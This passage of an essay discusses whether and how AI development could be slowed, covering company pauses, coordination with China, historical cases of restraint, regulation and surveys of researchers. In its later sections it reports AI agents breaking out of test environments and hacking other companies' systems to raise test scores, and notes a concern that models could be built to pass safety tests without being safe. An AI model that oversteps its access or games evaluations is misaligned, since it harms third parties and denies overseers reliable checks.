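Even visible steps by one company gain little time. In November 2026, alongside Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks but continued its other research. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expected this to delay full automation of AI research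 by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

### Slowing together

A coordinated slowdown does not use up anyone's lead if everyone slows by the same proportion. How long it can last depends on whether the agreement holds and how far behind the nearest developer outside it is. An agreement among American companies alone can therefore last longer than a pause by one of them, but their lead over Chinese companies still limits how long.

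Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide that time while preserving America's lead.

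Slowing down would be difficult without China, because American companies had a lead of three to seven months. If they alone delayed their progress by a year, Chinese companies would overtake them unless having less to copy or too few chips slowed the Chinese companies too. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States probably needed an international agreement. Lifland wanted American companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland thought the companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

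An agreement with China would also have to account for companies that are only slightly behind. If everyone agreed to stop but a company three months behind secretly continued at full speed, it would take the lead after three months, so the others would have to discover the cheating quickly. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom, even believing there is a 20% chance that the rival will build is enough to start a race.

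In September 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as attempts to contain China. It also reported that the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, had ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge. A week later Xi Jinping visited Washington amid intense interest in whether the two governments could agree on the pace of AI, but Volz and Metz reported low expectations of a serious agreement.

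In 2022 Grace pointed out that if the United States wants to slow down but does not dare to because of China, then China can propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to agree. She thought people in the safety community gave up too easily on influencing anyone outside the United States. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied, much as Americans did. Replies to emails are weak evidence about what governments will do. But if AGI is as dangerous as she feared, the Chinese government has as much reason as the American one to avoid building it too soon.

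## Whether AI could be slowed at all

Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, somebody else might eventually build AGI. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI ruin* that people can't just decide not to build it, because "GPUs are everywhere" (GPUs are the chips developers use to train AI) and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

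If all the powerful developers held back together, they would postpone the deadline for solving alignment but, in his view, not remove it. Removing it would require completely stopping both hardware and software progress worldwide.

### The moving deadline

Suppose it costs $1 billion to train the first dangerous system. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, and each year better algorithms halve the computing power needed, the same system costs $125 million after two years and about $2 million after six. Only a few companies can spend $1 billion on a training run, but thousands of organisations can spend $2 million.

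Besides cheap computing, the argument requires that at least one of the newcomers goes ahead and that nobody else can stop them. Yudkowsky thought both were likely. If a careful developer built only weak and harmless AI, he expected Facebook's researchers to destroy the world six months later. The careful developer would therefore need an aligned AGI powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was an AGI that destroyed every GPU in the world, though he said he did not advocate this.

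The best models that anyone can download now trail the leaders by months, which supports his view of how quickly others follow. He was less right about chips. According to The Epoch Brief, about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, so a halt in those two countries would cover most of the hardware. The remaining hardware would still become more useful as algorithms improved.

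Grace suspected that treating a finite delay as worthless was part of a wider bias. Her colleagues dismissed a regulation if it would miss even one dangerous project, and they assumed that no economic penalty could make a difference given the incentives to build AI. She also noticed that Yudkowsky, in his stories, assumes the world is full of groups that either want to destroy it or are badly mistaken about the danger. She did not take this for granted.

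Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI progresses. If hardware and algorithms both improved at half speed in the example above, the cost would take 12 years to fall to $2 million instead of six. Yudkowsky is right that the deadline would still exist, but it would come six years later. He evidently saw some value in trying to slow AI, because in 2023 he publicly called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs.

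In the summer of 2022, Grace's team asked AI researchers how much AI progress depends on its main inputs. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives their median estimates of how much less progress they would have expected if those inputs had been different in the past.

| Imagined change | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much research effort over the past decade | 25% |
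| Half as much funding over the past decade | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data over the past decade | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms over the past decade | 50% |
| Computing becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 60% |

If progress is steady, losing 35% of a decade's progress puts the field three and a half years behind. These are guesses about how the past could have gone differently, made before the largest increases in AI spending. Still, the researchers thought that a substantial cut in any of these inputs would slow AI but not stop it. They also expected slower improvement in chips to matter more than losing half the researchers, which counts in favour of limits on hardware over lc's plan to persuade people to leave their jobs.

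### The completion conjecture

Many people think that someone eventually builds every valuable technology. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a similar idea, the technological completion conjecture. He conjectured that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease".

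The conjecture is weaker than it sounds. It applies only if people do not effectively stop development, and it gives no dates, so it is consistent with a delay of a hundred years. Bostrom also described a much stronger view, that cutting funds for a dangerous field is futile because somebody, somewhere, will have a motive to continue. Grace thought Bostrom rejected it.

She gave penicillin as an example of how weak economic forces can be. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year and no one was trying to slow the research down.

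Grace also listed technologies that people had held back over safety or ethics, although she guessed they had considerable economic value. They included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. She put the list together quickly, and three of her examples are less similar to AI than they first appear.

### Strep A vaccines

Group A streptococcus, or strep A, causes sore throats and sometimes rheumatic fever, which can damage the heart. It kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

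The actual rule was much narrower. According to the FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005), the agency issued it in January 1979 to deal with old, poorly understood mixtures of bacteria that companies were selling for ailments such as colds, asthma and arthritis. The FDA's expert panel explicitly declined to condemn the purified vaccines that scientists were then testing on people, but vaccine developers came to believe the rule covered those too. The FDA removed the rule in June 2006, calling it obsolete and "a perceived impediment" to new vaccines.

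Morrison (2026) writes in *The FDA Could Clear The Path For A Strep A Vaccine* that researchers and funders had treated the rule as a ban on the whole field. They had some reason to be nervous, because in a trial reported in 1969, two of 21 vaccinated children definitely developed rheumatic fever and a third probably did.

Researchers therefore held back for 27 years, largely because of a misunderstanding. However, the rule may not have been the main obstacle. Twenty years after the FDA removed it, no strep A vaccine was in final-stage trials. Morrison put annual research funding at about $14 million, compared with $1.5 billion for HIV/AIDS, which causes a similar burden of disease. Most people who die of strep A live in poorer countries, and manufacturers see little profit in a vaccine.

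### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria, but after another scientist, Robert Pollack, told him this was dangerous, he consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked biologists everywhere to suspend three types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

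*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for MIRI, found that everyone complied with a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, although nobody enforced it and some scientists disagreed with it. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar meeting in February 1975 replaced it with safety guidelines that still ruled out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, then made its funding conditional on following the guidelines. Scientists relaxed them as they learned that the work was fairly safe, and by 2015 few constraints remained.

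As with AI, the danger was speculative and nobody had a standard method for estimating it, yet the scientists acted anyway. But the people who warned of the danger were among the most respected in their field, several of them future Nobel laureates, and they were worried about experiments that anyone could do the next month. Grace found no sign that they had prepared for dangers 15 years away. The field was also small. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that a similar agreement would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger.

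Some commercial interest already existed. Two of the technique's inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, applied for a patent in the same year as the moratorium, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. But they lost very little by giving up a few experiments for seven months, and Berg's committee had kept its list short partly so that others would accept it.

The same people probably could not have stopped for decades. Many of them attended Asilomar partly to keep the government from regulating them, and some believed on principle that nobody should constrain science. They also tended to think that only other people's experiments were risky.

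### Human cloning and gene editing

Grace thought human genetic modification was an especially good example, because many countries had barely pursued it even though it might make them more competitive. As far as she knew, they had not explicitly agreed to avoid it. That is only partly true, since European countries began signing a ban on human cloning in 1998. But China and the United States have not joined it, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person in the 30 years since scientists cloned a sheep.

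In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, a famous violation of the limits on human gene editing. He had worked largely in secret, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The punishment supports Grace's view that different cultures can arrive at similar limits, but it came after the children had been born.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible example that its researchers had not investigated, so the technology's economic value is a guess. A country that edited embryos to make its people more capable would also have to wait about 20 years for the children to grow up, while its rivals could watch and decide whether to follow.

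| | Who held back | For how long | Cost of holding back | Secrecy | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep A vaccines | Vaccine developers and funders | 27 years | Many lives, but little lost profit | Large human trials are hard to hide | Very little |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists planning three types of experiment | About 7 months, then guidelines | A short delay to research | A small laboratory could have cheated | Some, but the organisers kept it off the agenda |
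| Human cloning and gene editing | Scientists and clinics in most countries | About 30 years so far for cloning | Uncertain, and mostly far in the future | At least one scientist cheated | Slow to appear, if any |
| Advanced AI | Would have to include companies and governments | Unknown | Very large and immediate | Large data centres are visible, but their use is not | High |

None of the three cases combines large profits with high military value. Grace also listed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the record on those is mixed. Many countries have never built nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons.

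### When more money was at stake

Heninger studied three cases in which people gave up larger benefits. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the lessons.

One kind of geoengineering would spread particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion a year in damage from global warming, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. In the United States, safety oversight has made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build. During the COVID-19 pandemic, deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines might have made them available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

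This is partly because regulators get blamed when something they approve goes badly and get little credit when it goes well. Social disapproval also deters people, in addition to the law. An oil executive who paid to dim sunlight would seem villainous, and a company that built a nuclear plant without a licence would lose far more than the fine.

These sums are as large as those at stake in AI, but no company could have collected most of them, because a cooler planet benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it. AI Impacts considered this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show people resisting a strong temptation. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for their products, and Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI when the analysis appeared in 2023.

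A nuclear plant is also easy to recognise while it is being built, but inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous AI from one that is updating a search engine. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, so restrictions as effective as those on nuclear power could still fail.

Taboos can also end suddenly. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold.

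One LessWrong reader offered fusion power and spaceflight as similar examples, but governments slowed both mainly by cutting their own spending, and private investors now pay for most AI development. Another reader contrasted genetically modified crops with fossil fuels. Governments could restrict the crops at little immediate cost because they were new, but the whole economy already depended on fossil fuels. The economy has come to depend more on AI since 2022, but a ban on building stronger models would not require anyone to give up the existing ones.

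A more recent critic argued that no precedent combines all the difficulties of AI, where scientists disagree about the danger, restraint would be very expensive, and many countries would have to act quickly. This seems right, so the historical cases cannot show that slowing AI is feasible, but they do refute the general claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. One reply to the critic was that scientific agreement can change, since people are still gathering evidence and making arguments.

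### Coordination without treaties

Grace thought people imagined coordination as a treaty that every country signs and then constantly has reasons to break. She pointed out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand without any enforcement, because everyone knows what eating sand is like and almost nobody wants to do it. She argued that if building AGI would probably kill the people who built it, spreading accurate information about the danger might be enough to stop them.

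Grace thought that if many people came to see AI research as bad, some researchers who disagreed would still avoid it. People already avoid other things because of what others would think. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would seem strange. Rules about what people may say in public can survive even if few people agree with the reasons for them, because people risk criticism for failing to support the rules as well as for breaking them.

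She also thought countries might pass similar laws without negotiating, because every government has reason to fear losing power to machines whose goals nobody can check.

The comparison with sand works badly when builders disagree about the danger. One reader noted that companies usually decide whether to build something 1% better than the best existing AI, and rarely whether to build AGI. Such a step is usually harmless and produces prettier pictures or more accurate predictions about proteins. At some point a step may be fatal, but nobody knows which. If 99 laboratories refuse to take the next step and one thinks it is safe, that laboratory can still take it and expose everyone to the risk.

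Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each company that could build it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If three companies judge independently, there is a 27% chance that at least one builds it. With ten companies, the chance is 65%. Better information could reduce these mistakes, but each company's chance of error would have to fall to about 1% for there to be a 90% chance that all ten hold back. The risk grows as computing gets cheaper and more companies become able to build the system.

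Stigma and local laws are more useful here than information because they can deter people who remain unconvinced, but only if they reach those people. For instance, Zhipu released a model similar to Claude Mythos Preview for anyone to download, months after Anthropic had restricted access to its own. Either Anthropic's example did not convince Zhipu of the danger, or Zhipu gave more weight to the advantages of release. Any stigma that existed in California did not stop Zhipu, which is based in Beijing.

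### Whether clumsy rules would work

Grace didn't think it mattered much if politicians misunderstood AI and regulated it badly, as many people expected, if the aim was simply to slow a broad area of work. She argued that ignorant regulations do that every day, usually by accident. Lawmakers would need a detailed understanding only to speed something up, just as it takes much more knowledge to make a car run well than to mess it up. She estimated that European data rules and ethics reviews had accounted for perhaps more than half of the work on her recent survey.

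The researcher Steven Byrnes had predicted that AI regulation would fail because voters and politicians like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Grace could cite medicine as a counterexample, since it cures diseases and governments still regulate it heavily.

The strep A rule shows how much a clumsy regulation can slow research. But it also supports one commenter's objection that slowing AI helps only if safety research continues, and that American regulators might slow safety research even more than other AI work. The FDA wanted to stop companies from selling crude and possibly harmful mixtures. Those mixtures disappeared from the market, but the rule kept discouraging work on purified vaccines designed to avoid the same harm.

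Safety researchers often need to train or test models that behave badly. If every such experiment needed a licence, a large company could hire lawyers to get one, but a university group might give up. An exemption for safety research would help, but companies would then have a reason to describe their other work as safety research.

Critics also feared that rules would restrain careful developers first. The Asilomar guidelines are partial evidence against this. Companies followed them more rigorously than most universities did, although nobody required them to, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

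Vaccine developers had avoided work that the FDA permitted, but Nvidia went as close to the legal limit as it could after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. It soon developed the A800, a modified A100 chip that complied with the wording of the rules and could still be exported to China. AI companies have far more money at stake than strep A researchers had, so they are more likely to behave like Nvidia. Grace's claim is therefore less convincing for a rule with a precise loophole than for something like a licensing system, where officials can take a long time to decide.

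Rules made for other reasons may also have little effect on AI development. A privacy campaigner who had followed the field since the 1990s told LessWrong readers that the privacy movement had not stopped companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had done better at limiting what they could do with it.

Recent European law shows some of the same difficulty. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

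Before the AI Act's new powers took effect, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* disagreed about when a government would first restrict a model. Those who expected it early pointed to these powers as the earliest plausible trigger. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government action, and noted that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not what developers do before releasing it.

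Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI by 4 December because AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the market, but the company could still use it to develop the next one. Borlaug's proposed committee had the same weakness.

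American federal law had not gone as far. In October 2026 Congress was still considering rival bills. Under one draft, circulated by Anthropic, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). In November President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Neither Europe nor the United States has yet tried the heavy, indiscriminate regulation that would test Grace's claim about clumsy rules.

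### Whether people could be persuaded

Strong laws need support, and in Grace's experience most people could follow the case for AI risk, although many of her colleagues thought it was too difficult for the general public. She could not remember having trouble discussing the subject with strangers, and a make-up artist in a shop had given her a long speech about the dangers of AI. She suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals who argued with the safety community on Twitter.

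Her best evidence was the 2022 survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 12 June and 3 August, 738 answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17%. Each person received a random selection of the questions.

The answers about catastrophe depended on the wording.

| What the question asked about | Median probability |
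|---|---|
| The long-run effect of AI that outperforms workers at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

The 10% figure is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, and the difference may be due to chance. A specific story can also seem more probable than a general one because it is easier to picture. Grace's summary, that the median researcher sees a 5–10% chance of human extinction, combines answers to different questions. It is also slightly too strong, because all three questions allowed for outcomes other than extinction.

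Answers to the first question varied widely around the median. Of those who responded, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, while 25% gave it zero. The low response rate adds uncertainty, because nobody knows how the 83% who did not respond would have answered. In the extreme case that all of them would have answered below 10%, the share of researchers giving at least 10% would be about 8% instead of 48%.

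Researchers were also hopeful, on average giving a 50% chance to good or extremely good outcomes and 31% to bad or extremely bad ones. One commenter on Grace's essay thought that most researchers and policymakers considered the risks too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress. The commenter also thought that companies that spent almost nothing on safety were unlikely to give up profitable work altogether, and would be easier to persuade to fund research that might demonstrate the danger.

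The survey offers some support for that more modest request. Sixty-nine per cent of researchers wanted society to give safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But the survey had no question about whether they wanted AI progress to slow down, and someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still work on larger models. Grace thought that many people had accepted the arguments without changing what they did, and that it would not be hard to help them organise.

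Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023 and 2024, and she defended its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 version had 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. Critics of the series objected that AI researchers have no special insight into whether humanity will survive, and that asking them for a probability suggests they do. The objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as the true risk. It matters less for Grace's point about persuasion, which depends on what researchers believe, not on whether they are right.

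Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers described their concerns in their own words, only 3% were most worried about extinction, and it was not among the ten most common concerns. This is consistent with the earlier result, since a person may think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. But people usually campaign about what worries them most, so this is a reason not to expect many researchers to join an effort to slow AI because of extinction risk.

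The general public was uneasy about AI even before ChatGPT. Grace cited a nationally representative British survey in which only two of eight common ideas about AI's future produced more excitement than concern, namely that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer. Such opinions may be shallow. A professional pollster commenting on her essay warned that people who have never thought about an issue often make up an answer on the spot, and another commenter noted that support for a policy often collapses when the question includes its cost. Public concern about climate change was stronger and better informed, yet companies continued to extract fossil fuels.

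Grace also guessed that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI companies would slow things down a fair amount, though she admitted she had little evidence. By 2026 at least one of them, Amodei, was publicly arguing for a slower pace. But Lifland estimated that the training delay Anthropic announced would gain only a few days. The other nine would also have to agree, and they would have to slow their research as well as their largest training runs.

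## What campaigning might cost the safety community

A campaign to slow AI could hurt the people running it, even if it worked. In 2022 the AI safety community depended on AI companies for jobs, money and access to the newest models, and many of its members were reluctant to antagonize the companies.

### How the companies and the community became so close

Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace staff go to the same parties. Readers often asked him why safety advocates weren't more hostile to AI companies, or at least a little colder towards friends who took jobs making AI more powerful. He first pointed out that people who worried about AI had started the leading companies, partly in the hope of making AI safer.

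Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2008. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) traces much of the AI companies' early money to the safety community. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and had met a DeepMind founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor, also invested early.

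Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter about AI safety at a conference and helped found OpenAI a few months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist organisations, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the funder, joined OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is married to Karnofsky, left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of effective altruism's largest donors, soon invested $500 million in Anthropic. Leading effective altruists also encouraged talented people to work at these companies, and from 2015 they invited company heads to recruit at their conferences.

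These ties gave the community some formal power, but it did not last. Helen Toner, a former employee of Karnofsky's, took over the seat on OpenAI's board and in 2023 joined other board members in dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. He got his job back within days.

### Cooperate or defect

Alexander borrowed his terms from the prisoner's dilemma, where players either cooperate or "defect", breaking an understanding for their own advantage. Safety advocates could keep their alliance with the companies or "turn against them when they least expect". He thought the companies' safety teams did good work and that the companies treated them well. Advocates who campaigned against the companies might lose both the work and the goodwill.

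The safety community might also lose recruits. Most people who could become safety researchers were students, academics or open-source programmers who liked AI research and had nothing against safety. Alexander feared they would come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life. Friendly companies might also accept stopgap measures. He knew of one team that was trying to get everyone to agree on a policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Since a campaign could also make the careful companies lose their lead, he thought the case for turning on them was "pretty slim".

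Steven Byrnes expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". In a comment on lc's essay, he warned that blaming a researcher for hastening the apocalypse would make that researcher less willing to listen to the next person, even one with better arguments.

Another commenter on the essay had opposed calling for limits on AI until AGI began to seem close, and had wanted to win over the industry first. The commenter argued that governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though nearly all climatologists agree about the harm. Limiting them would be much harder if the only recognised experts on that harm were the oil industry's own engineers, which was roughly the situation with AI.

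Grace objected to the word "defection" because it implies that safety advocates owe AI researchers their silence, while the researchers keep their side of the bargain by building something dangerous. She granted that the companies might retaliate, but thought people should in that case say "we might get punished" and not "we shouldn't defect". She also feared that the label would make matters worse, just as someone who described every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner" would give their partner a reason to feel hurt by something innocent.

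Grace thought caution also served the researchers, who presumably did not want to destroy the world and often agreed that the risk was serious. Even if the safety community had too much to lose by campaigning, other people could campaign. She was irritated when people discussed what "we" should do without making clear who "we" were. Slowing AI could betray the alliance only if the safety community did it, and many people outside the community have a stake in the outcome.

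Grace's argument about words does not make retaliation less likely, and Alexander was mostly worried about practical losses. Her point about outsiders is stronger, although companies may not distinguish outsiders from the safety community if the outsiders use its arguments or money.

Byrnes's prediction looks too pessimistic now. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Sutskever and John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, commented in support. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, went further and wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

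The signatories wanted tools that would make a slowdown possible, not a slowdown itself. AI had also become far more capable in the four years before they signed, so they may have been reacting to the technology rather than to any campaign. But their statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who favours slowing AI becomes the enemy of AI researchers.

### Whether friendly companies slowed down

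Alexander had also hoped that friendly companies would slow down when it mattered. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said it might be best to pause when close to superintelligence and study the systems in minute detail. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026.

In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a system learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access, it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). After that pause, it ran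 its most advanced training without live internet access.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and tighter security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Date (2026) | Company | What it paused | What came before |
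|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Model training | Its agents broke into other companies' systems |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The July break-in |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident |

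Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks. Both can be true, because a company can fall behind its rivals without making dangerous AI arrive much later. Pretraining is only the first stage of building a model, and Anthropic's rivals did not have to stop. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of capabilities researchers into safety work, which is another way of slowing AI by Grace's definition.

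Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research may gain more time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The effect builds up because the wait applies to every new leading model, but researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait gained 126 days, about a third of the extra year that he had said could greatly reduce the risk.

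Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent accidents.

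Friendly companies did slow down, but only briefly, and OpenAI waited until something had gone wrong. Amodei also rejects a complete stop. In a passage that Lifland quoted, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. To keep its promise, Anthropic would have to give up that belief just when stopping would cost the company most.

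### Whether campaigners would stay honest

Habryka worried much more about what campaigning would do to the campaigners than about annoying the companies. In November 2022 he responded to the post on buying time by saying that the world would become a lot worse if more people followed its advice, even though such work was among the top candidates for what he himself should do. He thought some able people should try to gain time, but the prospect of a community of 10,000 people all trying to do so terrified him.

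He considered it much riskier to organise people around political action than around shared standards of reasoning. Campaigners need power, and he saw many tempting ways to get it by exaggerating or lying. He expected this to drive away honest people and to muddle the meaning of "alignment", for the community as well as the public. He especially did not want young people to spend their first few years in the field persuading others.

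One reader promptly asked why the community could not sacrifice a little integrity to win political power while the world was at stake, and recover it afterwards. Borlaug had already proposed some compromise of this kind in July, with a plan to campaign on bias and unemployment while hiding the fear of extinction.

The authors replied that Habryka's comment could mislead people who had not read the post. They said that only their outreach proposals involved going around convincing people, and that they had warned that the work carried serious risks and needed extremely competent people. But they had also recommended that roughly half of alignment researchers work on buying time, and it seems unlikely that so many would be extremely good at it.

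Rohin Shah had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and thought all but two gave clearly flawed arguments. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, seemed to do what its users wanted whenever it could. Many of the people Shah asked had no good explanation of why a larger version would stop doing so. Shah feared that mass outreach would gain time only by creating a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs". He also expected the most popular demonstration of an alignment failure to dominate public debate, however inaccurate it was.

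Shah was the only judge of his test, and one reader who expected to fail it thought they could learn to pass in one to three months. In January 2024 another reader credited Shah with foresight, reporting that many educated people online had come to regard the danger of extinction as hype that served the companies. Shah had feared that people would believe in the danger for mistaken reasons, but these people had mistaken reasons for dismissing it.

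### Whom to persuade

Larsen and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, discussed whether campaigners should talk to company staff in general or only to the people who make particular decisions. Wentworth thought 80% of the value lay in identifying and reaching those decision-makers. He argued that a firm selling software to hospitals does better to find out who chooses the software at each hospital than to advertise in medical magazines. Likewise, someone who wants a company to stop publishing its advances should find whoever decides what to publish and explain the reasoning to them.

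Larsen agreed that these people mattered most, but he thought ordinary employees could influence them. He believed that OpenAI had only about a hundred employees and that good arguments would therefore spread there. He imagined a junior employee noticing during a training run that a model was rapidly becoming far more intelligent than any human. In this scenario, the employee stops the run and takes the evidence to OpenAI's leaders, who warn DeepMind. Both companies stop building larger models and use roughly human-level AI to solve alignment in the six months or so before another developer catches up.

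Wentworth doubted that good intentions would survive a large company's incentives. As organisations grow, managers can no longer follow everyone's work, so they reward what is easy to see. Google's engineers, for example, build showy new features to get promoted when fixing bugs would be more useful. Similarly, if employees earn praise or promotion when their model passes safety tests, they may have a reason to build models that pass without being safe, even if they are vaguely aware that AI could cause extinction.

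A company could keep its tests secret or reward people who discover new failures, but Wentworth expected every such remedy to work only partly. Larsen thought the problem would be even worse if several companies relied on the same tests. This is a serious weakness in plans to delay AGI by testing for danger. Wentworth noted that a promise not to publish advances is easier to enforce because violations are obvious.

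Wentworth had expected employees to game the tests. In July 2026, AI agents did so themselves by attacking Hugging Face to raise their scores.

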